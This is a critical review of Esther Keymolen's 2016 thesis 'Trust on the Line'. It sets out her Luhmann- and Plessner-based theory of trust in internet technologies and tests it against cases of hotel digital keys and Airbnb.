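# Esther Keymolen's "Trust on the Line" (2016) and its account of trust on the Internet

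## The book's question and the ideas about trust behind it

*Trust on the Line* (2016), by the Belgian-born philosopher Esther Keymolen, is a study of why people rely on websites, apps and connected devices they know are risky. Keymolen defended it as a doctoral thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam on 21 April 2016. Jos de Mul and Valerie Frissen supervised it, and TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, funded it. Wolf Legal Publishers published a 286-page trade edition on 10 October 2016. The thesis is free to read in the university's repository, and page numbers here refer to that version.

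Keymolen has degrees in music and philosophy, and her field is the philosophy of technology. From 2008 to 2011 she worked for the WRR, the scientific council that advises the Dutch government on policy, where she co-wrote a book on digital government and researched digital records in youth care. On page 19 she states that she assumes, from the philosophy of technology, that people have to be understood in their surroundings and that all their dealings with the world are mediated, so a technology shapes what its users perceive and do instead of only passing it on.

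The book opens with someone lying in bed with a smartphone, who reads that the NSA, the American intelligence agency, has built back doors into the Internet, is not surprised, and checks the weather. Later the same person looks for the green icon in the browser before logging in to the bank, deletes a letter from a Nigerian prince, and clicks on a holiday advertisement that has been following them around the web. Keymolen asks how people can trust when they know of clear reasons not to. She first took this for a paradox about the Internet, but came to think that it describes trust in general. To trust is to act as if one were sure how things will go while knowing that one cannot be sure, and anyone who knew the future would not need to trust.

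The evidence of trust at this point is that people keep using the services. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone may keep using a bank's website without trusting anybody, simply because they have no practical alternative. The introduction treats continued use and trust as the same thing. Some of the vocabulary Keymolen later borrows helps to distinguish them, since it has separate words for trusting a person, relying on a system, and simply taking the world as it comes. She declines to give a final definition of trust (one review she cites counted more than 70 definitions in the empirical research on trust between organisations alone) and works with this family of related concepts.

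### Luhmann: trust as a way of coping with complexity

Most of the book's ideas about trust come from Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist who published a book on trust, *Vertrauen*, in 1968. An English translation appeared in 1979, together with another work, as *Trust and Power*. Luhmann wanted to know what trust does for people and set aside the question of whether it is good.

Luhmann starts from the idea that the surroundings of any living thing hold more possibilities than it can respond to, so it has to select. He calls this surplus of possible events and actions complexity. Humans have a harder time with it than other creatures because they know that things could have gone differently and still might. Facing all of that at once, Luhmann writes, "is beyond human endurance".

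Complexity has two sources, other people and time. Other people are free to see things their own way and act on what they see, and nobody can look into their minds. Time adds complexity because many futures are possible but only one will happen, and a person has to act before finding out which.

Trust deals with both in the same way, by reducing complexity without removing it. In an example Keymolen uses in passing, someone lends a scarf to a friend and acts as though it will come back. The scarf may still end up forgotten on a train, but the lender has stopped attending to that possibility. Luhmann speaks of a movement towards indifference, in which certain dangers remain but no longer get in the way of acting.

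Luhmann thought that models for calculating correct decisions miss the point of trust altogether. In his view, people do not work out the odds and then trust when the odds are good, and the reasons they give for trusting serve mostly to keep up their self-respect and to justify themselves to others. Trust does require something to be at stake, though, and the harm from a betrayal may be greater than the benefit from trust that proves warranted. When nothing is at stake, Luhmann speaks of hope.

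Luhmann also held that trust starts with small favours and moves to larger ones, and that it deepens only where the other person acts freely. An employee has to do more than the job requires to show their own reliability, because carrying out a direct order shows nothing about it. Luhmann went further and held that trust is really tested when the other person could gain by abusing it. Keymolen notes on page 40 that many scholars find this extreme and think that a run of good experiences is enough.

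### Familiarity, confidence and trust

People can only trust within a familiar world, a background of shared norms and expectations that they do not question. Luhmann (2000) complained in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first published in 1988, that trust had never been a topic of mainstream sociology. The essay separates three states that people confuse in ordinary speech.

Keymolen explains familiarity, confidence and trust with everyday cases on pages 40 and 41. Familiarity is the background, in which the question of disappointment does not come up. She calls confidence the default setting. A person crosses a bridge without wondering whether it is safe, and carries money without wondering whether it will be worth anything tomorrow. Disappointment is possible, but the person disregards it because the alternative would be permanent uncertainty. Trust, in the strict sense, involves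 some choice, as when a parent leaves a child in someone's care.

The difference between confidence and trust is clearest when things go wrong, because people blame others for misplaced confidence and themselves for misplaced trust. If a bridge collapses, the people on it blame the government for skimping on maintenance, but if a childminder turns out to be negligent, the parent says, "I should never have trusted her." This test works only after a disappointment, so a parent whose childminder never fails may never learn whether they felt trust or confidence.

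### Möllering's leap of faith

Luhmann describes what trust achieves but says much less about how people with incomplete grounds for trust come to act as if the matter were settled. Keymolen found the sharpest statement of this problem in the work of Guido Möllering, a professor of organisation and management. Möllering's *Trust* (2006) sorts existing research into three schools. One explains trust by reason, so that people trust when they estimate that the other party is likely to behave well. Another explains it by routine, since people who keep to known rules and roles are easy to take for granted. The third explains it by what Möllering calls reflexivity, in which people who begin to cooperate with little trust may build it up step by step.

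In the chapter *The Leap of Faith*, Möllering objects that all three schools confuse the bases of trust with the process of reaching it. He compares them to the blind men in the Indian fable who each describe a part of an elephant. Keymolen turns the objection into a question for each school. When does someone who reasons have enough certainty to act? What does someone who relies on routine do about the chance that the other person will act out of character? And if trust grows from cooperation, how does anybody take the first step? In each case the person needs what Möllering calls suspension, or the leap of faith. They stop looking for more evidence and go ahead, still vulnerable, expecting that no harm will come.

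In *The Nature of Trust* (2001), Möllering traced this idea to the German sociologist Georg Simmel. He argued that Simmel had recognised a "further element" in trust, a kind of faith, which later authors influenced by Simmel, including Luhmann, had left underdeveloped. Keymolen sets out to develop it, and calls the gap that the leap crosses a hiatus. The leap may not explain much, since saying that people suspend their doubts comes close to restating that they act in spite of them. But if Möllering is right, good reasons alone are never enough to produce trust, however many there are.

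### Why modern life needs trust in systems

Luhmann thought that trust in individual people could no longer be enough in modern societies. A bank customer cannot get to know everyone who handles the money, and a patient cannot check what the doctor learned. Both rely on the system as a whole, including the training, second opinions, audits and other controls built into it. Luhmann called this system trust. When it fails, people blame outside causes, as they do when confidence fails. In Keymolen's example, they say that everyone had an account with that Icelandic bank. In his later work, Luhmann seems to use "system trust" and "confidence" interchangeably. System trust differs from familiarity because people know that others made the system and might have arranged it differently.

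Luhmann expected technology to increase the demand for trust, because new technology creates things that nobody can foresee. He did not expect technology to make trust unnecessary by bringing events under control.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, whom Luhmann influenced, supplied the historical account that Luhmann's book on trust lacks. As Keymolen presents it, Giddens sees three changes in modern societies. Social relations no longer depend on sharing a place. Money and bodies of expert knowledge lift activities out of their local setting, so that a person can deal with strangers on the other side of the world. And knowledge about society continually feeds back into society and changes it, so that any established finding is open to revision. Local custom can't sustain trust under these conditions. People put their trust in what Giddens calls abstract systems, mostly without noticing,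 each time they draw cash from a machine, swallow an aspirin or drink tap water. They can hardly opt out, since even someone who refuses to use nuclear power will suffer from a meltdown.

Giddens also held that people meet such systems at access points, where a layperson deals face to face with someone who represents the system. Keymolen illustrates this on pages 75 to 77 with a flight she took from the Netherlands to a conference in Canada. Because she is afraid of flying, she reminded herself before boarding that flying is safer than driving (a footnote specifies that this is true per kilometre but not per journey), that the airline, KLM, had an excellent record, and that sensible people fly all the time. This wasn't enough, and she found herself watching the cabin crew for signs of nerves. They were laughing and helping passengers to their seats, and one of them smiled at her, so she sat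 down and fastened her belt. After take-off the crew drew a curtain across their cabin, and her anxiety came back.

Giddens explains the curtain by drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between frontstage and backstage. Professionals keep part of their work out of sight because it needs concentration, because even experts make mistakes, and because luck plays a larger part than they would like the public to see. In front of the public, they appear calm. Keymolen knew that the crew could not have saved a failing aircraft and that her safety depended on the system behind them, but their manner still mattered. She adds that visible checks, such as a steward making sure the doors are shut, may strengthen trust alongside the internal controls that Luhmann had in mind.

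A single anecdote from a nervous passenger illustrates this mechanism but cannot show how common it is. It also fits the definitions poorly. Confidence means not considering alternatives, but Keymolen was preoccupied with them at the aircraft door. Fear had brought her reliance on air traffic much closer to trust in Luhmann's strict sense.

Giddens thought Luhmann drew this same border too rigidly, since personal and impersonal trust mix at access points. He read Luhmann as separating trust from confidence by whether a person consciously weighs other courses of action. Keymolen replies (pp. 73–74) that Luhmann's distinction is less strict than Giddens makes it. For Luhmann, people can trust quite carelessly, and the distinction rests more on whether the possibility of disappointment depends on their own earlier behaviour, which they may see only in hindsight. She grants that this makes the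 distinction subjective and that one attitude can quickly turn into the other.

Keymolen's reply to Giddens is partly convincing. She is right about Luhmann's remarks on careless trust, but her own summary of him (p. 41) ties trust to considering other options and confidence to putting them aside, so Giddens did not invent the criterion he attacked. Their positions are close in substance, since both hold that system trust and interpersonal trust are intertwined. Keymolen says Luhmann acknowledged this without working it out.

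### The earlier dispute over trust online

When Keymolen began her work, philosophers had been arguing for about a decade over whether trust could exist on the Internet. The best-known sceptic, Philip Pettit, starts *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004) by separating trust from reliance. The washerwomen of Königsberg could rely on Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same hour every day, but they were not trusting him. For Pettit, trust requires that the other person knows of the reliance, and that the one who trusts expects this knowledge to give the other an extra reason to act as expected.

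That expectation can rest on either of two beliefs. I may believe that you are loyal, virtuous or at least prudent. Or I may believe that you want to be well thought of. By trusting you, I show that I think well of you, and you will lose that good opinion if you let me down.

Pettit argues that neither belief is reasonable between people who meet only online. We judge character by face (expressions and gestures), frame (how a person gets on with others we know) and file (our record of their past behaviour). Online all three are missing, since anyone can write from several addresses or imitate someone else's. Everyone there in effect wears the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story. The appeal to good opinion also fails. If nobody online has grounds for thinking well of a stranger, the stranger will not see my trust as a sign of esteem and will take me for a fool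 or a swindler.

On page 21, Keymolen summarizes Pettit as saying that trust between people who know each other only online is impossible. Pettit's paper is more guarded. He denies that such trust can be *rational*, but he sets aside the trust that invented online characters may earn from one another and does not object to trust between friends who write to each other. In the last paragraph, he also allows that technology might one day supply what is missing. That concession matters because his argument depends on what the Internet was like in 2004. A service that ties each account to a checked identity and keeps its reviews has a kind of file on each user, so a good reputation there becomes worth protecting. In the same journal issue, Victoria McGeer's *Developing Trust on the Internet* (2004) is more hopeful and suggests that dealing with the risks of online trust may help people become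 more mature in trusting.

In his paper, Pettit also rejects the suggestion that trust essentially involves a leap beyond rationality, a point the summary leaves out. On his account, trust is distinguished by its effect on the person trusted, and it can be perfectly reasonable. Someone who accepts this account has much less need for Möllering's idea of a leap.

Helen Nissenbaum, then at Princeton, approached the subject from the engineering side. Security experts and online retailers were promising that passwords, firewalls, digital certificates and monitoring would make people trust the web. In *Securing Trust Online*, Nissenbaum (2001) replied that such measures do too much and too little. They do too much because trust requires that the other party could do harm and is free not to. She quotes Luhmann, who held that trust can be built only where abuse is possible. A person near a violent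 psychopath in shackles feels safe at best, which is not the same as trusting him. Nissenbaum also cites a review of research on organisations, which found that surveillance can weaken people's own motivation to behave well. She does not establish whether that finding carries over from offices to websites.

Nissenbaum argues that security does too little because it keeps out intruders but leaves insiders alone. The insiders she means are respectable companies with every right to be there, which track visitors, collect their data and place cookies, small identifying files, on their computers. She compares this to people bolting their doors against strangers, even though American figures showed that strangers committed only 22 per cent of the murders in which the relationship between killer and victim was known.

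Nissenbaum argues that a fully secured Internet would suit banking and shopping but drive out much that is creative, political or odd. She is answering an objection she takes from the American jurist Richard Posner, that trust is only a poor substitute for information, so nobody should miss it where certainty is available. She wanted pockets of high security, with safety nets against catastrophe elsewhere. Some later authors took her to deny that online trust is possible. Keymolen disputes this in a footnote, and Nissenbaum's 2001 paper supports Keymolen's reading, since it ends with advice on how to make room for trust.

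Keymolen identifies two gaps in this literature (pp. 19–20). First, most authors treat trust as a relation between two persons, often two rational calculators, and pay little attention to the setting or the technology between them. Morgner (2013) similarly noted in *Trust and Confidence* that the distinction between personal trust and system trust had remained secondary in the literature. Second, those who write about trust online tend to refer to an "online world" without saying which platform, service or device they mean.

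Both complaints apply to Pettit, whose paper treats email, chat rooms and the web as one place. They apply less well to Nissenbaum, who discusses particular tools. She deliberately leaves out trust in hardware and software, which she calls confidence and says deserves separate treatment. Keymolen also names exceptions, including a study by Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek that looks at medical telemonitoring and artificial limbs. Her remedy was to examine specific devices and services through four layers, the four Cs, and to draw on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner to explain why human beings face a hiatus.

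## The book's theory of trust on the Internet

Luhmann held that only human beings know that things could turn out differently, but he did not ask what gives them this knowledge. Keymolen takes an answer from Helmuth Plessner (1892–1985), a German philosopher and a founder of philosophical anthropology, the philosophical study of what a human being is. She relies mainly on his *Die Stufen des Organischen und der Mensch* ("The Levels of Organic Life and the Human Being", first published in 1928).

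### Plessner and the second hiatus

Plessner begins by distinguishing living from lifeless things. A stone stops where the air begins, whereas a living thing maintains its own boundary and has to deal with its surroundings across that boundary to survive. Keymolen calls the gap between a living thing and its surroundings the first hiatus. In her reading (p. 59), this gap is why every living thing faces complexity in Luhmann's sense.

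Animals steer their bodies from a centre, usually a nervous system, but Plessner thought they live wholly in the present. An animal that meets an enemy can flee or fight, but it can't work out afterwards how to do better next time. People also live from a centre, but they can view themselves from outside as well. Plessner calls this eccentric positionality, meaning that people occupy a position outside their own centre. It opens a second hiatus, which animals lack, between people and their own experience. Because of this hiatus, people know that the world could have been otherwise, that others are free to act as they choose, and that their own feelings may unsettle them.

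On this view, uncertainty is part of being human, and more information cannot remove it. Keymolen also concludes that a theory of trust should cover people's reliance on the physical world and their trust in themselves, as well as relations between people.

Plessner distinguished living from lifeless things by how they appear to an observer, not by experiment, and research on animals could challenge his view that they know only the present. The theory of trust doesn't need that view, only the claim about people, which is hard to deny. A more serious limit is that the second hiatus explains why there is a gap for Möllering's leap to cross, and why the gap never closes, but not why one person leaps while another with the same evidence holds back.

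### Three principles and their consequences for trust

Plessner drew three principles from eccentric positionality (pp. 56–58), and Keymolen later uses them to organise her analysis of smart artefacts.

The first is that people are artificial by nature. They have no ready-made place in the world, so they have to build one out of tools, language, customs and institutions. What they make has effects they did not intend and cannot fully control, which Plessner called its "own weight". Technology therefore helps people cope with uncertainty but also creates new uncertainty.

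Mediated immediacy means that people reach the world only through intermediaries such as words and tools, yet experience it as direct. Nobody has direct access to another person's intentions, so dealing with others always takes some trust. People also tend to forget the intermediaries between them and the person they are dealing with.

The utopian standpoint is the longing for a final certainty that would close the hiatus. Plessner saw religion as its main expression, although people who can imagine a god can also doubt one. Keymolen argues that technology has taken over part of religion's role in Western societies. The danger for trust is that this longing may become faith. A person with faith, as Keymolen uses the word (p. 156), believes that the future is certain, while someone who trusts does not.

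Keymolen concedes that Luhmann would probably have disliked her combining his work with philosophical anthropology, but she does so because she finds it fruitful. In 1968 he wrote that his theory of social systems agreed on important points with a sociology that started from philosophical anthropology, and he referred his readers to Plessner. Twenty years later he said, "Philosophical Anthropology, I have never liked it". Keymolen reports two explanations for the change, that the approach had gone out of fashion and that Luhmann wanted to be free to develop his own theory.

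Neither explanation shows that Luhmann was wrong to change his mind. Keymolen's better defence is that she builds mainly on his early book on trust, where he cites Plessner on a point she needs, the break between the familiar and the unfamiliar (p. 47). Luhmann's later work is harder to combine with Plessner because he came to deny that people share any world of meaning, and a familiar world of shared norms fits badly with that. Keymolen takes the distinction between confidence and trust from his 1988 essay, but it does not seem to depend on this denial.

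### From a network of colleagues to a network of curators

Since trust needs a familiar world, Keymolen asks in her fourth chapter whether the Internet can be one. She thinks it was at the start. In 1969 American researchers linked the first four computers of the ARPANET, a network funded by a defence agency, and they ran it largely through personal contacts and telephone calls. Keymolen draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who argues that they assumed most problems could be left for later users to solve, and that those users would be competent and mean no harm. They put connection ahead of security. From 1 January 1983 the network ran on TCP/IP, a common set of rules that let almost any device join and treated all data alike.

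This worked partly because, as Zittrain notes, the people who used the network had also designed it. The early Internet is much better evidence that colleagues can trust one another than that an open network creates trust among strangers. Keymolen is wary of those who hoped for such trust among strangers, and she finds a utopian belief in the activist John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration, in which he told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace.

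Companies moved onto the Internet in large numbers in the 1990s, and governments took a stronger position from about 2000. These curators keep the familiar world stable by maintaining the standards and equipment that let people go online without thinking about them. If users had to decide each time whether to trust the underlying network, many would give up on it. But curators also use the Internet for their own ends. Besides the NSA's back doors, Keymolen mentions the Iranian authorities, who used social media to find activists in 2009, and the Turkish government, which blocked Twitter in March 2014 with elections approaching. Manufacturers also keep control of the phones they sell and can alter them remotely.

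In Keymolen's account, control can help or harm trust. A policed network may be more predictable, and predictability makes trust easier (p. 112), but complete control would leave people with nothing to trust one another about. Keymolen calls for a balance but does not say where it lies.

### The four Cs

Engineers describe computer networks in layers, so a designer can work on one without understanding the rest. Their standard model has seven layers, from the electrical signal up to the application. Scholars in other fields often reduce these to three (infrastructure, code and content) and add layers of their own. Ronald Deibert and colleagues, who studied cyber warfare in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, added one layer for regulation and another for ideas. Zittrain objected that a narrow focus on the network leaves out the devices through which people use the Internet.

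Keymolen's version has four layers (pp. 23–26 and 95–100). Context is what users experience when they deal with the world and with one another through their devices. Construction is design, which means the architecture of the network in the fourth chapter and the hardware and software of particular devices and services after that. Curation concerns who is in charge, whether governments, international organisations, companies or civil society groups. Codification covers the rules, from laws and technical protocols to terms and conditions and unwritten norms.

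Keymolen usually writes "construction" in the thesis, but she writes "code" on page 107 and in the published abstract of the book. The abstract also describes curation as business interests and codification as legal implications. The wider definitions in the thesis are more useful, since an intelligence agency that taps a network is a curator but not a business.

The four Cs (context, construction, curation and codification) work better as a checklist of what to examine in any one service than as a set of layers. Despite their origin, they are not layers in the engineers' sense, because nothing passes through them in a fixed order as a message passes through the layers of a network. They also overlap. Keymolen says that curators set rules partly through how they design a device, so a default setting can belong to both construction and codification. The overlap does little harm when the aim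 is to overlook nothing, but it makes it harder to trace a fault to a single layer.

Keymolen intends the four Cs both to describe trust and to evaluate it. As a descriptive tool, they are meant to make analysts look beyond what users see. She also proposes that ethicists and policymakers use them to judge whether people's trust is justified and to find the level at which a measure might strengthen it. They can use the framework to decide where to look, but it doesn't include the standard they need for judging whether trust is justified.

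### Devices that are never finished

The fifth chapter, which Keymolen calls the heart of the book, turns to phones, apps and other smart artefacts. She describes the relation between people and technology as mediation, in which people and their devices shape each other. She rejects the view that technology is a neutral tool, as in the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people, and the opposite view that technology drives human life by its own force.

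A device can influence its users strongly or weakly. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, distinguishes between forcing, persuading and seducing. A website forces its users when they have to accept the terms before they can enter. An energy meter persuades people to save energy by showing them how much they use. The Facebook app seduces people into sharing news with more people than the family and close friends they had in mind.

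The purpose and design of most devices become settled after a while. The sociologist Wiebe Bijker studied how the bicycle developed until everyone concerned agreed on what it was for and what it should look like. Users can also change a device after that point. Telephone companies added text messages to mobile phones as a gimmick, but huge numbers of customers started using them, and manufacturers redesigned the phones for typing.

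Smart artefacts never settle in this way, Keymolen argues (pp. 135–137), because they stay connected to their makers after the sale. A company can keep changing an app and can use the data it collects to find new uses for the app. The owner, by contrast, can change the background picture or buy a colourful sleeve. When WhatsApp began to show blue ticks beside messages that the recipient had read, users who disliked the ticks could leave, complain or put up with them. After enough users complained, WhatsApp let people switch the ticks off. Keymolen thinks that leaving is often too great a sacrifice, since it has become hard to function in Western society without services such as Google and Facebook.

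The WhatsApp case supports her point that a company can alter a familiar thing overnight, but it also shows that users can push back when they see the change. She grants in a footnote that some devices won't fit her description. Her argument is strongest for changes users do not see, such as a company quietly altering their privacy settings. Such a change need not breach trust at once (p. 143), but it may do so later, when users find out the device is not what they took it for.

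### Easy design and invisible visibility

The philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that people stop noticing a tool while they are using it. Keymolen gives the example of writing her doctoral thesis, when she sees the text and forgets the computer until it crashes. Makers of smart artefacts encourage this forgetting by hiding the software, sealing the case and choosing the settings in advance, so that the user only has to ask whether the device works.

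Keymolen calls this state confidence, and a temporary fault need not end it. She does not condemn users for it, because nobody could get through the day if they had to understand every device they used. She objects that people who ask only whether a device works may never ask whose interests its design serves (p. 153). Keymolen (2018) makes the same point in *Trust in the networked era* about an app with a slick design. Its users may trust it because it is easy to use, while the parties behind the screen want something else.

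To explain what these parties gain, Keymolen starts from a thermometer, the American philosopher Don Ihde's example of a device that people read to learn about the world. A thermometer shows the same temperature to everyone who looks, but a smart artefact may show each person something different. And while users look at the world through a phone, curators look at the users through the data it collects. Keymolen calls this invisible visibility (p. 151), because users become visible to curators in a way that they cannot see.

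Keymolen compares curators with the experts behind air travel, whose work stays within a limited domain, whereas what curators do with data can reach far beyond the device. A shop may charge someone more because they use a Mac, or a data broker may sell their details to an insurer, and they would have no way of knowing. People notice how other tools work when they break down, but breakdowns reveal little about online tracking. Someone who keeps seeing advertisements for flights they don't want may realise that somebody is tracking them, but not who, and the clumsiness of the advertisements may even reassure them. Tracking that works well gives no such sign. Keymolen has no figures on how often tracking affects prices or insurance, though she cites a 2010 finding that almost 80 per cent of the most visited websites used tracking technology.

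### Can people trust without knowing it?

Invisible visibility leads Keymolen to doubt that users can be said to trust curators. On page 154 she writes that people can have trust or confidence only if they know that they depend on someone and have something at stake. Users know too little about what curators do out of sight to meet this condition. But on page 14 she says that people often discover only after a breach that they had trusted someone, and she defines confidence as a state in which people put the alternatives out of their minds.

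One can defend Keymolen by distinguishing awareness of depending on someone from awareness of trusting them. Someone who lends a friend a scarf knows that the friend might lose it, but may not think of this as trust until the scarf is gone. This distinction accounts for the remark on page 14 but not yet for confidence, because a person crossing a bridge gives no thought to depending on anyone.

Keymolen therefore needs a weaker condition, that people would recognise their dependence if asked. Someone crossing a bridge could say that somebody has to maintain it, but someone checking the weather on a phone often could not say which companies receive their location or what might result. She comes close to this condition on page 155, where she asks only for "some understanding of the relation one is in".

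With that change, her conclusion holds. People can be confident that a device will work without being confident in everything its maker does with their data, so a company cannot cite its millions of users as proof that they trust it with their data. This also complicates the book's opening question. The person who read about the NSA in bed and then checked the weather knew that others might be watching, but not who was watching at that moment or what would follow. Keymolen does not say how much someone must know for carrying on to count as trust.

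### Interpersonal system trust

The last part of the argument comes from the utopian standpoint. Ihde noticed that people want the powers a technology gives them without the technology itself. Online platforms seem to make this possible. Strangers can look at each other's photographs and reputations and get in touch, and some enthusiasts concluded that the Internet had brought back the trust of village life. Keymolen thinks they left out the system. A company with its own interests designs the meeting place, sets the rules and encourages some kinds of behaviour.

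She calls the result interpersonal system trust (pp. 159–160), a term she had defined in 2013. People experience their dealings as being between two persons, while a system they hardly notice helps shape those dealings. Someone who relies on an airline knows there is a system and meets its staff. On a platform such as Airbnb, people lose sight of the system, although it still affects them. *Mediated trust*, an article on a similar theme, uses the term "technology-mediated trust" and covers trust in institutions as well as between persons.

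In the published abstract, Keymolen says that trust no longer rests on dealings between people and has become "completely mediated by technologies". In the thesis, she makes the weaker and more plausible claim that trust between people survives in a changed form.

Curation distinguishes interpersonal system trust from other kinds of trust. Mediation alone cannot, since Keymolen holds that all human dealings are mediated, including telephone calls. A telephone company connects two people who have already chosen to speak, whereas a platform company can influence whom they find and what they learn about each other. The concept leaves open whom people blame when a stranger from a platform lets them down. By Luhmann's test, people who blame themselves had trusted, while people who blame the company had confidence in a system. The chapter has no evidence from users about whom they blame.

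At the end of the chapter, Keymolen borrows two conditions from Kiran and Verbeek that come close to the standard the four Cs lack. People can entrust themselves to a technology if it leaves them room to take a stand on its influence and they have the skill to recognise that influence and adapt the technology to their own purposes. Smart artefacts meet both conditions poorly, because their curators stay out of sight and their designs are closed. Keymolen still prefers to call these challenges rather than problems, since people made the devices and could make them differently. A phone can work without passing its owner's data to third parties, but companies have a strong incentive to build phones that do pass it on, because data are their main source of money.

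## Three cases: hotel keys, Airbnb and personalised services

Keymolen applies the four Cs to hotel keys, Airbnb and online services that adapt to each user. For these chapters she used company websites, privacy policies, sales brochures, press reports, court decisions and other people's studies, mostly as they stood in 2015. She did no interviews or experiments of her own. These sources can show that a company has the means and a motive to do something, and why its users might not notice, but not how often the company does it, how many users would mind, or whether they trust anyone less as a result. Keymolen writes in her epilogue (p. 253) that the framework needs social scientists, lawyers and technologists as well as a philosopher.

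### From a weighted key to a phone

The hotel key case comes from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and philosopher who argued that any account of how people deal with one another has to include objects. In his example, from 1990, a hotel manager wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk when they go out. Asking them and putting up a sign both have little effect. Then an inventor attaches a heavy metal weight to each key. Most guests now hand in their keys, even if they are no more considerate than before, because they want to "get rid of an unwieldy object that deforms their pockets", as Latour puts it.

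Keymolen retells Latour's story of the hotel keys as a story about trust (pp. 172–174). The manager cannot run a hotel without giving out keys, and cannot be sure of getting them back. Once the keys have weights, the manager relies on the guest and the weight together, which Keymolen calls distributed trust. Guests can still walk off with the key. A guard at every door would stop this and make trust unnecessary, but would probably drive guests away. The story is a thought experiment, so it explains how an object could change what people expect of each other, but it is not evidence of how hotel guests behave.

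The plastic keycard reduced a hotel's potential losses. Tor Sørnes, a Norwegian inventor, devised one in 1975 with a pattern of 32 holes, which allowed more than four billion codes. He had heard that an intruder raped the singer Connie Francis in 1974 after entering her hotel room through a sliding door that only looked locked. In 1976 a court found that her hotel had breached its duty of reasonable care, and hotels became more willing to pay for good security.

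If a guest loses a keycard, the hotel makes another one and the old card stops working, so the manager no longer needs to trust guests to return their cards. If the locks are connected to a central computer, staff can also cancel a card from the front desk. Guests are safer too, because a metal key usually carried the hotel's name and the room number, and in the 1960s and 1970s such keys sold for $500 on the black market. But hotels now have to rely on the companies that supply the cards and locks.

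On 28 July 2014 the hotel chain Hilton announced that guests would be able to open their doors with a smartphone. Keymolen applies all four Cs to this digital key. The context is the guest's own experience, which is mostly one of convenience. Guests choose a room from a floor plan, skip the front desk and hold the phone near the lock. In a 2010 trial, a Stockholm hotel lent phones to 30 guests, all of whom saved time.

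The phone, lock and hotel software form one network that can do much more than open doors. The lock supplier Assa Abloy sold a module that shows where a guest last used a key. Hotels can also use small Bluetooth transmitters to track guests who have installed the hotel's app as they move around the building, and send them an offer when they pass the pool. Hotels and suppliers kept the details of their security secret, so guests had to trust that the system was secure.

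Keymolen finds a commercial motive in her analysis of curation. Hilton's head of digital services expected a high return from brand loyalty and from selling extras through the app. Codification shows how the hotels divided the risks. Hilton's privacy policy put data about the use of the digital key in a category that the company could disclose "for any purpose". Marriott's terms excluded liability for any loss connected with a digital key, even if the hotel was negligent. Keymolen compares this with the 1976 ruling and wonders whether such a clause would hold up in court.

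Keymolen concludes that hotel and guest have changed places (pp. 193–195). The hotel used to trust the guest with a key, and now the guest has to trust the hotel with a record of their movements and preferences. This reversal is too neat, because guests always relied on hotels to keep intruders out, as the Francis case shows, and hotels collected plenty of data before 2014 (Keymolen calls the digital key "the icing on the cake"). It is more accurate to say that the hotel's risk from a lost key has almost gone and the guest faces a new risk from the data. It is also odd, by Keymolen's own account of what trust requires, to say that guests now trust the hotel with this data, since many won't know about the tracking.

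Keymolen handles this better in her 2018 article in the philosophy of technology journal *Techné*. She replaces the four named layers with the formula "A trusts B to do X" and a group of related concepts, including vulnerability, positive expectations and agency. The formula separates two questions that the thesis tends to treat as one. A guest may, for example, trust the phone to keep strangers out of the room without having thought about who will see the data.

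The article calls these physical privacy and informational privacy. The keycard protected both because it had no name or room number on it. The phone may protect the room just as well while exposing the guest's data. Keymolen now says only that the new risk "potentially" reverses the roles. But she covers the law in less depth than before, leaving out both the Francis case and Marriott's terms. The evidence about guests is nearly the same. The article ends by calling for interfaces that show users whom they are dealing with and where their information goes.

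### Airbnb and the village

In *What's Mine Is Yours* (2010), Rachel Botsman and Roo Rogers argued that "technology is reinventing old forms of trust". People in a village behaved well partly because everyone would hear if they did not. Travellers far from home had no such protection, so they turned to hotels. On a platform with public reviews, a host who cheats one guest may lose others, even if the two never meet again. A good record becomes an asset, which Botsman and Rogers called reputation capital.

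This argument allows for users of ordinary kindness and a company that plays an active part. Airbnb supplies profiles, reviews and secure payment, and leaves users to judge each other. Many people were willing to do so. By July 2015 Airbnb had more than 35 million registered users and 1.2 million places to stay, although it did not routinely check anyone's background.

Keymolen agrees that Airbnb could not exist without trust between strangers, but denies that this is the old kind of trust. Her sources include Airbnb's help pages and engineering blog, academic studies, and legal documents from New York.

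At the level of context, reviews are a poor guide. Georgios Zervas and colleagues found that nearly 95 per cent of 600,000 listings had 4.5 or 5 stars. Eyal Ert and colleagues found that review scores had no effect on prices, and put this down to the scores being so alike. Guests might still avoid hosts with bad scores, but there were hardly any such hosts. The host's photograph did affect guests, though only 8 per cent of them mentioned it. Benjamin Edelman and Michael Luca found that non-black hosts charged about 12 per cent more than black hosts for equivalent places. Villages had their prejudices too, so this finding weakens the hope that the Internet would free people from prejudice more than it weakens the comparison with a village.

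Hosts and guests find each other through a search ranking whose details Airbnb keeps secret. The company has said in general terms that the ranking favours hosts who answer quickly and do not cancel. From April 2015 it also took account of hosts' preferences, such as length of stay, and matches rose by 3.75 per cent. Airbnb's design therefore affects whom people consider trusting before they read any reviews.

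Keymolen's strongest evidence concerns curation. In 2011 travellers ransacked the home of an Airbnb host who blogged as EJ. She accused the company of abandoning her, and it then set up a safety team that included former intelligence officers. Airbnb gives each user a trust score and blocks messages that mention Western Union, a sign that someone may want to be paid outside the site. Before the 2013 Super Bowl in New Orleans, employees phoned every group of eight or more to remind them to take care of the homes.

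Airbnb also stopped users from exchanging telephone numbers before a booking. This made fraud harder and protected the company's fee, then 6 to 12 per cent of the price, but it prevented hosts from using the numbers to check who a guest was. Unlike a village, the platform has an owner that takes a share of each transaction and can limit what users find out about each other.

However, the telephone calls weaken Keymolen's claim (p. 203) that sharing platforms, unlike airlines, have no staff who act as the human face of the system. Employees who ring guests, answer a 24-hour helpline and settle disputes play that role. Interpersonal system trust may therefore be closer to Giddens's account of access points than she suggests, although most users meet the staff only when something has gone wrong.

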